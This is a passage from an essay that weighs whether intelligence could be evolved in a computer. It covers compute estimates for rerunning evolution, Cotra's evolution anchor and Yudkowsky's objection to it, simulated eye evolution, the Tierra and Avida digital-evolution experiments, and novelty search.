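3. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. That is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed.
4. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

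Researchers measure the computation required in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a computer's speed in FLOPS, or operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total FLOP for a year-long run is the computer's speed multiplied by that number.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
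| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10^40 | about 3 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 | about 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a mistake. Their least demanding models need two to three orders of magnitude less than 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, or 1 to 10 FLOPS. Simulating 10^34 neurons would therefore take at least 10^34 FLOPS, a thousand times the published figure. Perhaps they divided 10^34 by 1,000 without first multiplying it by the 1,000 FLOPS per neuron.

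The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and they estimated that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, the fastest machine would reach just under 10^31 FLOPS after a century. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not be enough, and it would fall only just short of their published figure. Reaching the corrected figure would take about 120 years.

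### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast when the computing power to train "transformative" AI would become affordable. Transformative AI is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared the training of such software with six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is the amount of computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

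*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out her calculation. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. About 10^21 animals were alive at any given time, and the average one performed about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

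Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Both figures depend on neurons taking little computation to simulate, so their agreement does less to confirm either one. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10^4 FLOP per second allows only about 30 for each. If a simulation had to reproduce each neuron's electrical behaviour, at 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, it would need tens of thousands of times more computation.

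For comparison, the research organisation Epoch estimated that the largest AI training run as of September 2025 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2025 training run | Orders of magnitude remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 3 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^11 | about 12 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | about 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 | about 15 |
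| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 | about 25 |

Training runs have probably grown since then, but a run ten times as large would narrow the gap by only one of roughly fourteen orders of magnitude. Energy is also an obstacle. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take about 10^29 joules. Humanity uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so it would take more than a hundred million years to use that much. A straightforward rerun is infeasible without enormous savings in computation or energy.

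### Where the savings might come from

Much of what natural selection did is irrelevant to an engineer trying to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that an animal with a short, dangerous life has little time to benefit from learning. Selection for intelligence may therefore be weak even where intelligence is useful. Much of the selection in nature comes instead from contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Lineages also keep producing mutations that have always been lethal, and get stuck with designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could select for problem-solving alone, screen out the lethal mutations, and use tests that gradually get harder.

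Shorter or simpler tests might save even more computation. An insect that lives for thirty days is alive for about 2.6 million seconds. If 26 seconds of simulated behaviour were enough to judge it, testing would take 100,000 times less computation. An engineer could also run the tests in an abstract world, such as a simple game or a set of mathematical problems, where the candidates don't need muscles or a digestive system.

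Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all they know. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* assumes that better algorithms could reduce the requirement by at most five orders of magnitude, to 0.001 percent of its 2020 level. That would lower Cotra's figure to 10^36 FLOP, still about two billion times the 2025 training run.

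Cutting the computation by 25 orders of magnitude would bring the corrected low estimate down to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a good graphics card can do in under an hour. Researchers have used far more than that on evolutionary algorithms without getting anything close to human intelligence. So either the methods they know don't cut the computation nearly that much, or a rerun would take far more computation than the low estimate.

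The savings also make the simulation claim harder to defend, because each one comes from leaving out something that happened on Earth. Suppose someone evolved an intelligent program using short tests in an abstract world and a score that rewarded only reasoning. This would still be selection, but it would hardly be a rerun of animal evolution. Its success would count against the simulation claim by showing that most of the natural process was unnecessary.

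### Bodies, worlds and failed planets

The estimates so far cover only nervous systems, but brains evolved in bodies, and bodies evolved in a physical world. A simulation would have to compute both, which adds to the total computation. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an argument by Jennifer Lin that a rerun would need a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs like the one evolution explored. Lin thinks the environment could take up a significant fraction of the total computation, but doesn't expect it to hold back progress in AI.

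The amount of computation required depends heavily on how realistic the environment has to be. The highest figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's list of criticisms is 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. Shulman and Bostrom think such pessimism is probably unfounded, since the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than one that also rewarded fast instincts and sharp eyesight. Shulman and Bostrom also considered putting the evolving brains into robots, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But robots operate in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

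Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find out how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence, but they made little progress and dropped the question after about fifteen hours. They also came to doubt its value for their purpose, because an estimate for an imaginary, simplified world would reflect only someone's opinion of what evolution might take, and the evolution anchor was supposed to measure what it actually took.

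A rerun might also fail. All these totals cover simulating only one Earth, and because of the selection effect, our existence may not be good evidence that one is enough. If only one in a million planets where nervous systems evolved also produced human-level intelligence, a programmer would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise the total from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the forecaster Ege Erdil proposed a correction of up to this size. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, no computer could ever make enough attempts.

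I think these problems are serious for anyone who wants to repeat what happened on Earth, but much less so if the aim is only to get the result. An engineer who can simplify the world and discard failing runs early does not need to simulate a million complete Earths.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10 percent of the weight in her forecast. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her combined result was a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Most of it is an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988 with Moravec, who had predicted humanlike AI by about 2010 from a comparison with the brain.

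Yudkowsky's main objection is that machines need not use computing power the way brains or evolution do, so we can't infer how much an engineer will need from how much nature used. For example, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be silly to expect intelligent machines as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. He also expected new methods to keep lowering the requirement in ways nobody could forecast. He therefore thought Cotra's dates were both poorly supported and too late.

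Defenders of the forecast replied that the evolution anchor was meant as a bound on how much computation engineers would use, and that Yudkowsky had mistaken it for a prediction. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound" because, if human design methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, engineers should need no more computation than evolution did. Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this. He argued that if engineers predictably find methods that need less computation, then a forecast centred on 2050 is too late, and isn't a good upper bound on the date either.

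The reply successfully defends the anchor, because an upper bound can be far too high and still be correct. But the bound is uncertain, because the computation needed to simulate a world, and to include planets where intelligence never evolved, could push the real total above 10^41. Anyone who gives this reply also abandons the simulation claim, because engineers don't have to repeat evolution if they can be expected to do better than it did.

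Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and finds that her assumptions have mostly held up better than her critics'. But he no longer finds a forecast centred on the 2050s plausible, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that the dates were too late, but the evolution anchor was not necessarily the cause, since it had only a tenth of the weight.

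### Evolving eyes as a shortcut

Evolving a single organ and the behaviour that goes with it takes much less computing than rerunning all of animal evolution. Tiwary, Young and colleagues at MIT, Lund University and elsewhere did this for the eye in *What if eye...?* (*Science Advances*, 2025). They simulated simple animals as spheres with eyes around the equator. An animal's genes described the number and position of its eyes, their light receptors, pupils and lenses, and the size of the neural network that processed the images. More than 10^20 combinations were possible. The first animals had one eye with a single receptor, so they couldn't form an image.

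The simulation had two loops. In the inner loop, each animal's neural network started from scratch and learned a task by trial and error, for up to a million steps. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm compared the trained animals and used the results to choose the genes of the next generation. Each generation had 16 animals, and most runs lasted 50 to 100 generations. Offspring inherited eyes but not learned behaviour, so selection favoured an eye only if an animal could learn to use it. The algorithm also adjusted its mutations according to patterns among the candidates it had already tried, so variation was not blind.

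The researchers used three tasks:

- **Navigation:** get through a maze with striped walls as fast as possible without hitting anything.
- **Detection:** find the food among similar-looking spheres, where the poisonous ones differ only in how their pattern is rotated.
- **Tracking:** do the same while the spheres move.

An animal earned 10 points each time it reached its goal and 1.5 points for each unit of progress. It lost 10 points each time it touched poison and 2 each time it touched a wall. The algorithm used the animal's average score over six trials as its fitness.

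The simulated animals evolved different eyes for different tasks. Those that had to navigate first evolved many single-receptor eyes around the body, rather like an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many evolved fewer eyes with more receptors, and the population eventually settled on seven eyes with four receptors each. This arrangement is unusual in nature, though the Strepsiptera, a small group of parasitic insects, have something like it. Tiwary and colleagues suspect that true compound eyes did not persist because the simulation omitted some of their advantages. Animals that had to detect food evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with a grid of 15 by 15 receptors.

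In a second experiment, the researchers kept these forward-facing eyes and let only the optics evolve. At first, they let only the pupil size change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which sharpened the image but let in very little light. After 30 generations, the researchers allowed lenses as well. Performance dropped because the first lenses had random shapes. Over the next 20 generations the lenses became slightly convex, and after that they began to focus properly, so the pupils could widen again without blurring the image. Lenses spread because animals with sharp, bright vision found more food, although the score did not reward lenses directly.

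A third experiment varied both the size of the neural network and the sharpness of the eyes. Larger networks performed better only if the eyes improved too. This gives some support to the view that a rerun would need bodies as well as brains, at least for tasks that depend on the senses.

Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* says that the digital creatures received no instructions, but also that the researchers gave them tasks. Dan-Eric Nilsson, the Lund biologist on the team, said more precisely that nobody had instructed the computer how a visual system should arise. The scores specified what an eye had to achieve, and the search found a way to do it, so the selection was extrinsic. Each run also rewarded a single task, whereas an animal in nature has to feed, escape and mate with the same eyes.

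The researchers supplied much more than a score. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* explains that they started from the elements of a camera, such as sensors, lenses, apertures and processors. A single mutation could add a complete eye, both sides of the body always matched, and every animal came with a powerful learning algorithm that it didn't have to evolve. These choices were reasonable because the researchers wanted to test ideas about why eyes take the forms they do. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which uses task scores to study the evolution of colour vision, also describes its model as a way to test hypotheses, not a literal replay of history.

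With these shortcuts, Tiwary and colleagues needed to test only about 3,200 designs, whereas nature has 10^19 insects alive at once. But they knew in advance what an eye is for, and could measure success with three simple tasks. Intelligence would be much harder to measure this way, because it includes the ability to handle situations that nobody thought to test. Animals that evolve to do well on a fixed set of tests might be good at nothing else. The team suggests combining several tasks, or letting predators and prey evolve together. An animal's success would then depend partly on the other animals, so the experimenters would not have to think of every challenge themselves.

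## Tierra and Avida: self-copying programs started by hand

In the eye experiments, a separate algorithm scored the simulated animals and built each new generation, so the animals did not copy themselves. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, thought this kind of arrangement limits what evolution can produce. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that if a simulator does the copying, its author must also decide in advance what deserves to be copied, and the organisms can't "invent their own fitness functions". He therefore built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), in which programs copy themselves without being scored.

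Self-copying programs already existed. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) traces them back to Darwin, a game that programmers at Bell Labs played in 1961. In it, two programs in the same memory tried to stop each other from running. In a later game, Core War, some of the most successful programs filled the memory with copies of themselves. Computer viruses also copy themselves. But none of these programs evolved. One obstacle to evolution is that a random change to an ordinary program almost always breaks it.

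### How Tierra works

Ray avoided this problem by designing a machine language that tolerates mutation. It has only 32 instructions, comparable in number to the 20 amino acids that DNA encodes. Many ordinary machine languages include numbers in their instructions, so a mutation can produce any of billions of variants. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to build any number it needs by flipping and shifting bits.

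Ray also changed how programs jump from one piece of code to another. A Tierran program gives a short pattern, such as 0001, instead of the numbered address an ordinary program uses, and the system searches nearby for the complementary pattern, 1110. Ray took this idea from proteins, which bind to each other when their shapes match.

The programs live in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only in its own part of the soup and in a part it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code. A routine called the slicer gives every program a short turn on the processor. When the soup is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It usually removes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue.

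Mutations occur mainly during copying, when the system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, 3 to 8 percent of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain a mistake. The system also flips bits elsewhere in the soup and occasionally carries out an instruction wrongly.

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand and gave it only the ability to copy itself. It is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are blanks that form the patterns for jumps. The ancestor finds its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves a space of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. It then releases the copy as an independent program and starts on the next.

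Tierra meets all of Lewontin's conditions. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) make the general point that evolution among such programs is real, even though their environment is simulated. Selection in Tierra is also intrinsic, because the reaper penalises errors but doesn't set a goal for the programs to reach.

### Parasites and their rivals

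Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that after he put a single ancestor in the soup, its descendants filled the available space within about 400,000 instructions. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions.

One kind of parasite arose when a single-bit mutation turned the pattern that marked the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copied only those 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, so they could not reproduce alone. But when one searched for the routine, it could find a neighbour's and run that.

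Parasites had less code to copy, so they could spread faster than their hosts. When they became too common, many had no host within range. Their searches failed, which counted as errors, and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey often do in nature.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite got around it. Hyperparasites evolved next. They could reproduce alone but could also take over a parasite's processor. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite.

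Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. In this population, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Programs of 27 instructions then appeared between these cooperating neighbours and took over their processors. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

This sequence supports Ray's case for intrinsic selection, because he had not programmed any of these relationships or rewarded them with a score. Each new type of program changed the conditions for the others. But the new abilities all concerned the single problem of how to get copied.

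### Why short programs won

When every program gets equal turns on the processor, a program that needs fewer steps to copy itself leaves more copies. The shortest self-copying program Ray reports had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor steps. The ancestor needed 839 for its first copy, so the shorter program was 5.75 times as fast.

A clever program would be at a disadvantage in this soup, like the earlier example with a planning routine. By Ray's figures, the ancestor uses about 10 processor steps for each instruction it copies. A 20-instruction arithmetic routine, which has no benefit in Tierra, would therefore add roughly 200 steps to the 813 the ancestor normally needs for each copy after the first, making reproduction take about a quarter longer.

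Selection for speed can still produce intricate code. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. This saved time because the program had to check less often whether it had finished. Human programmers also use this technique, called unrolling the loop. The program was only 36 instructions long, but Ray considered its algorithm much more complex than the ancestor's.

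In some runs, Ray removed the advantage of being short by giving programs processor time in proportion to their length. Programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. Allocating time this way did not reward solving problems, and Ray does not describe any new problem-solving ability among the programs.

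Schmidgall got a similar result with neural networks. Each of his programs trained a network to write out the program's own text, then launched two mutated copies of itself. Only 16 programs could run at once, and new ones replaced the oldest. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to make a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. Selection made the programs learn faster, but they learned only their own text. Schmidgall acknowledges that the mutations changed only a few settings, such as the size of the network, so the programs could not have evolved a fundamentally different behaviour.

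In Schmidgall's *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, organisms had to survive in Atari games and robot simulations. They received no reward, but those that lived longer left more offspring. Schmidgall reports that many populations performed about as well as systems trained with rewards. This shows that a population can learn a task without a score, but the experimenter still chose the task by deciding what would kill the organisms.

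### Avida and the hardest function

Avida, an earlier system, used processor time much as Schmidgall used survival. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they can also earn extra processor time by performing tasks, which lets them reproduce faster. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (2023) calls it the most widely used software for digital evolution research. Avida combines both kinds of selection, because nobody picks the winners but the researchers decide which tasks earn extra time.

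In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution produces an ability that depends on many parts. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. A copy of the ancestor contained 0.225 mutations on average. Programs got processor time in proportion to their length, so being short was not an advantage in itself.

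A program could also speed itself up by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions did any logic. This was NAND, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1, and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, and they can work like this:

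| Operation | A=1, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=0, B=0 | Function | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = NAND(A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | NAND | 2 |
| Q = NAND(A, P) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | OR_N | 4 |
| R = NAND(B, P) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | OR_N | 4 (once only) |
| S = NAND(Q, R) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR | 16 |
| NAND(S, S) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | EQU | 32 |

Every intermediate result in this recipe is a simpler function that the researchers also rewarded. The evolving programs didn't have to follow the recipe, but it shows why simpler functions might lead to EQU. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2^25 (more than 33 million) times as fast for its length as one that performed none.

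The researchers ran 50 populations for about 16,000 generations each, and 23 of them evolved EQU. They ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, even though these populations tried more different programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million in the first group). There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so neither group could find EQU by trying them all. The first group did better because selection kept the useful pieces along the way.

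### How one population assembled EQU

Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, so Lenski and colleagues could follow one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step where an offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 had no effect on it.

The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Those 35 did not have to appear together, although someone who saw only the finished program might think so. Simpler functions already used 22 of them, and a single mutation made the last change needed for EQU.

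The mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that exact code. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. To find out whether the harmful mutation had contributed, the researchers reversed it in the first program that could perform EQU, and the program lost that ability. The same test showed that two other populations had also depended on a mutation that was harmful when it first appeared. A program can therefore be less fit than its parent and still lead to a new ability, provided its descendants improve before selection removes them.

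The populations took very different routes to EQU, needing from 51 to 721 steps. None of the eight simpler functions was essential, because each was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 successful programs. In further experiments, the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations in each environment. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every function earned a reward. The difference was not statistically significant.

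### Did the researchers build in the answer?

Mind Matters, published by the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, has criticised Avida at length. The institute promotes intelligent design, the view that life shows evidence of a designer. Mind Matters' *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* argues that if EQU evolves only in the right environment, somebody has to design that environment. On this view, the researchers have merely moved the design from the organism to its surroundings. The article adds that every population starts from a program with a copying loop that somebody wrote.

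Lenski and colleagues anticipate the first objection. They accept that the complex feature they studied could build on simpler useful ones, but reply that evolutionary theory requires this. Darwin never claimed that an eye could evolve if only a finished eye was useful.

This is a good reply for biology, where an environment can reward intermediate forms without being designed to. Dim light, for example, makes even a crude eye useful. The variety of solutions also shows that the rewards didn't specify how to perform EQU. But the objection is stronger when applied to creating intelligent software, because the researchers chose their rewards knowing which simpler functions might help, and nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence.

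The critics are also right that the copying loop in Tierra and Avida was written by hand. Both systems start with a self-copying program, so they can't show how one might arise. Random program soups have no hand-written ancestor, so researchers can use them to study that question.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, makes a different complaint in Mind Matters' *Why Software Cannot Just Evolve*. He wrote a short BASIC program that lists the prime numbers up to 101, and he reports that it stopped with a syntax error when he changed one random character. He infers that software can evolve only if someone directs the mutations or builds a system that tolerates them.

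Ray had made the same observation about ordinary code thirty years earlier, which is why he designed a new language. Avida tolerates mutations because any sequence of its instructions will run, even if it does nothing useful. This doesn't direct the mutations towards a solution, and most of them are still harmful or have no effect. Stevens's test shows that BASIC is a poor language for evolution, but it isn't evidence against evolution in languages that people designed for it.

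### Programs that evolved to learn

Programs that perform logic functions such as EQU are still far from intelligent, because they do the same thing every time. Pontes and colleagues asked whether Avida programs could evolve associative learning, the ability to connect a cue with a response. Their first programs could reproduce with a single instruction but could not sense, move or learn.

Each program lived on a winding trail of nutrients and could read a number at every location. Zero meant the trail went straight on, and −1 meant the program had left the trail. Two other numbers meant "turn left" and "turn right", but the system picked these at random for each new program, so a program couldn't inherit their meaning and had to learn it during its own lifetime. It gained points for each new nutrient and lost points whenever it stepped off the trail, and a higher score made its offspring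 run faster.

The researchers tested four environments, with 50 populations in each. In three of them, the trail began with a pattern that stayed the same from one generation to the next. In those three, 54 of the 150 populations evolved programs that could finish the trail, but only 11 did so mainly by learning. Another 42 relied on error recovery, in which the program always turned the same way first and stepped back if that was wrong. A program that learned made this mistake once, stored the number that had led to it, and turned correctly from then on. Learners typically scored 97 to 99 percent, and programs that used error recovery scored about 80 percent.

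In the fourth environment, even the first turns were unpredictable. None of its 50 populations evolved learning or even got past the first turn, although learning would have been just as useful there. As with EQU, the harder ability appeared only where simpler ones had already brought some success.

A second experiment, with 900 populations, swapped the meanings of the two turn signals late in the trail. In 18 populations, programs evolved that could learn the new meanings, and in 10 of those, they could do it repeatedly. They could also learn a new pair of numbers partway along the trail, although the experiment had not selected for that.

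In one lineage, a single mutation made the program store the current number after each mistake, so it learned from mistakes instead of only recovering from them. Its score rose from 81 percent to 98 percent. The instructions for storing a number had been present for many generations without doing anything useful.

Mind Matters objects that the researchers supplied ready-made instructions for sensing and moving, which would need many genes in a living thing. This is true, so the experiment is a poor guide to how long learning took to evolve in animals. But the researchers did not supply learning itself, which always required many instructions to work together. They also repeated the first experiment without the instruction for stepping backwards, and many programs evolved a substitute from other instructions.

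These programs are slightly intelligent by the working definition, because they can cope with numbers that none of their ancestors encountered. But they learn only which of two numbers means left and which means right. Pontes and colleagues suspect that learning was rare partly because error recovery already worked well and a longer algorithm takes more time to run, so selection sometimes favoured a faster program over one that could learn.

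### How much depended on luck

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, tried to find out when learning became likely. They ran 200 populations on a simpler version of the trail, and 16 of them, or 8 percent, evolved learning and kept it. Another 140 ended up with error correction.

The researchers then restarted evolution from earlier ancestors in four of the successful lineages, usually about 50 times from each ancestor. In one lineage, learning evolved in 20 percent of the restarts from step 400, 44 percent from step 450, and 84 percent from step 500. Learning didn't appear in the original lineage until step 537. Some single mutations raised the chance of evolving learning by at least 25 percentage points, though they seemed unimportant when they occurred. Ferguson and Ofria caution that they mostly chose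 the shortest lineages, which may not be typical.

Ferguson and Ofria could rerun evolution and count the failures, which no one who studies the history of life can do. They counted 184 populations that failed. Whether a population evolved even this simple ability depended heavily on its history. The 8 percent figure applies only to their setup, so we can infer little from it about how likely intelligence was on Earth.

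### Why evolution in software stalls

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised a broader objection in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), which Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes at length. He reviewed the successes of evolutionary algorithms and found that they had improved solutions to well-defined problems but had never produced substantial software from scratch without human help. He attributed most of the progress to faster computers that could search more possibilities.

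Yampolskiy considers several explanations. Most useful programs may be impossible to reach through a series of small improvements, or evolution may need far more computing power than anyone has. Darwin's account of evolution may also be incomplete, though Yampolskiy calls this an extraordinary claim that would require ruling out all the other explanations.

The Avida results support the first explanation. When populations could earn a reward only for EQU, they had no path of small improvements to it, and none of them evolved it. With the same language and mutation rates, nearly half the populations evolved EQU once simpler functions also earned rewards. So a failure to evolve software doesn't imply that Darwin was wrong, because the same process can fail in one environment and succeed in another. Yampolskiy also wrote before researchers began using language models to propose changes to programs,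 which makes useful variants much more common.

Evolution may also stop producing anything new. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared how much new adaptation kept appearing in the fossil record and in Echo, an artificial ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland. Adaptation kept accumulating in the fossil record, but not in Echo. Echo works differently from Tierra and Avida, so this is only indirect evidence about them.

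Ray's own runs provide more direct evidence. When selection favoured short programs, each population shrank to a minimum length and stayed there, however long he let it run. Some reached 22 instructions, but others got stuck at 27 or 30, even though shorter programs were possible. Programs shrank fastest when about one in four had a mutation each generation, but at two to four times that rate the populations often died out, as Eigen's error threshold would suggest.

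Other runs kept changing for longer. When Ray favoured large programs, the programs in most populations levelled off at several hundred instructions, but in one population they kept growing past 23,000. This growth in length isn't evidence of new abilities. Ray described Tierra as open-ended and hoped that programs would keep creating new challenges for one another. The parasites show that they can do this for a while.

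Small populations and short runs may explain some of the stalling. Even Ray's run of fifteen billion instructions would have taken only about ten days at the speed he gives for the larger computers he used. But more time would not help a population of 27-instruction programs if every small change makes them worse. And if copying quickly is all that matters, selection would not favor intelligence however long the run.

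Software can therefore have everything on Lewontin's list, with or without a goal, and still not become generally intelligent. In Avida, researchers got further by rewarding simpler abilities on the way to a harder one, but they could do this only because they had some idea of which abilities would help.

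## Novelty search: selection without a target

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, wanted a search that would work even when nobody knew which simpler abilities would lead to a harder one. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), they proposed novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

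### How a sensible score can mislead

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm is breeding robots to find the exit of a maze, and it scores each robot by how close it is to the exit when time runs out. The exit is due north, but a wall blocks the way, and the only open route starts south. A robot that drives straight into the northern dead end scores well, while one that sets off along the correct route and stops partway scores badly. The algorithm copies the first robot and discards the second, so the whole population soon sits in the dead end, where every small change lowers the score.

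In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a goal like this deceptive. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to escape. They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because the stepping stones become harder to predict. Programmers often try to avoid the problem by keeping the population diverse, but the search still follows the same misleading score. They can also train candidates on a graded series of tasks, as long as somebody knows which tasks lead to the goal.

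### The algorithm

Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour as a list of numbers. For a maze robot, this can be the position where it stops.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared.
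3. Take the average distance to those *k* behaviours as the novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy and mutate the candidates with the highest scores, and repeat.

In symbols, the score of candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

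For example, let the robots start at (0, 0) with the exit at (0, 10), and let earlier robots have stopped at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 4), (0, 7) and (0, 8). With *k* = 2 and ordinary distances, three new robots would score as follows:

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to exit | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 9) | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 0) | 10 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
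| C | (6, 0) | 11.7 | 5 and 6 | 5.5 |

A search for the exit would copy robot A, which is closest to the exit. Novelty search copies robot C, even though it is furthest away, because no robot has been to that part of the maze before. Doing badly is not enough to earn a reward. Robot B gets none for failing to move, because an earlier robot also failed to move.

The reward doesn't last. If the archive later includes robots that stopped at (6, 0) and (6, 1), another robot that stops at (6, 0) will score only 0.5. So C's descendants can inherit its ability to get there, but they have to use it to stop somewhere new to keep scoring well.

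Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is better than trying everything, because many different networks produce the same behaviour and walls limit where a robot can go. A robot that can't steer around walls will end up in one of a few places, and once the archive contains those places, new robots have to steer better to score well. The underlying algorithm they used, NEAT, also helps because it starts with small neural networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

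### Mazes and walking robots

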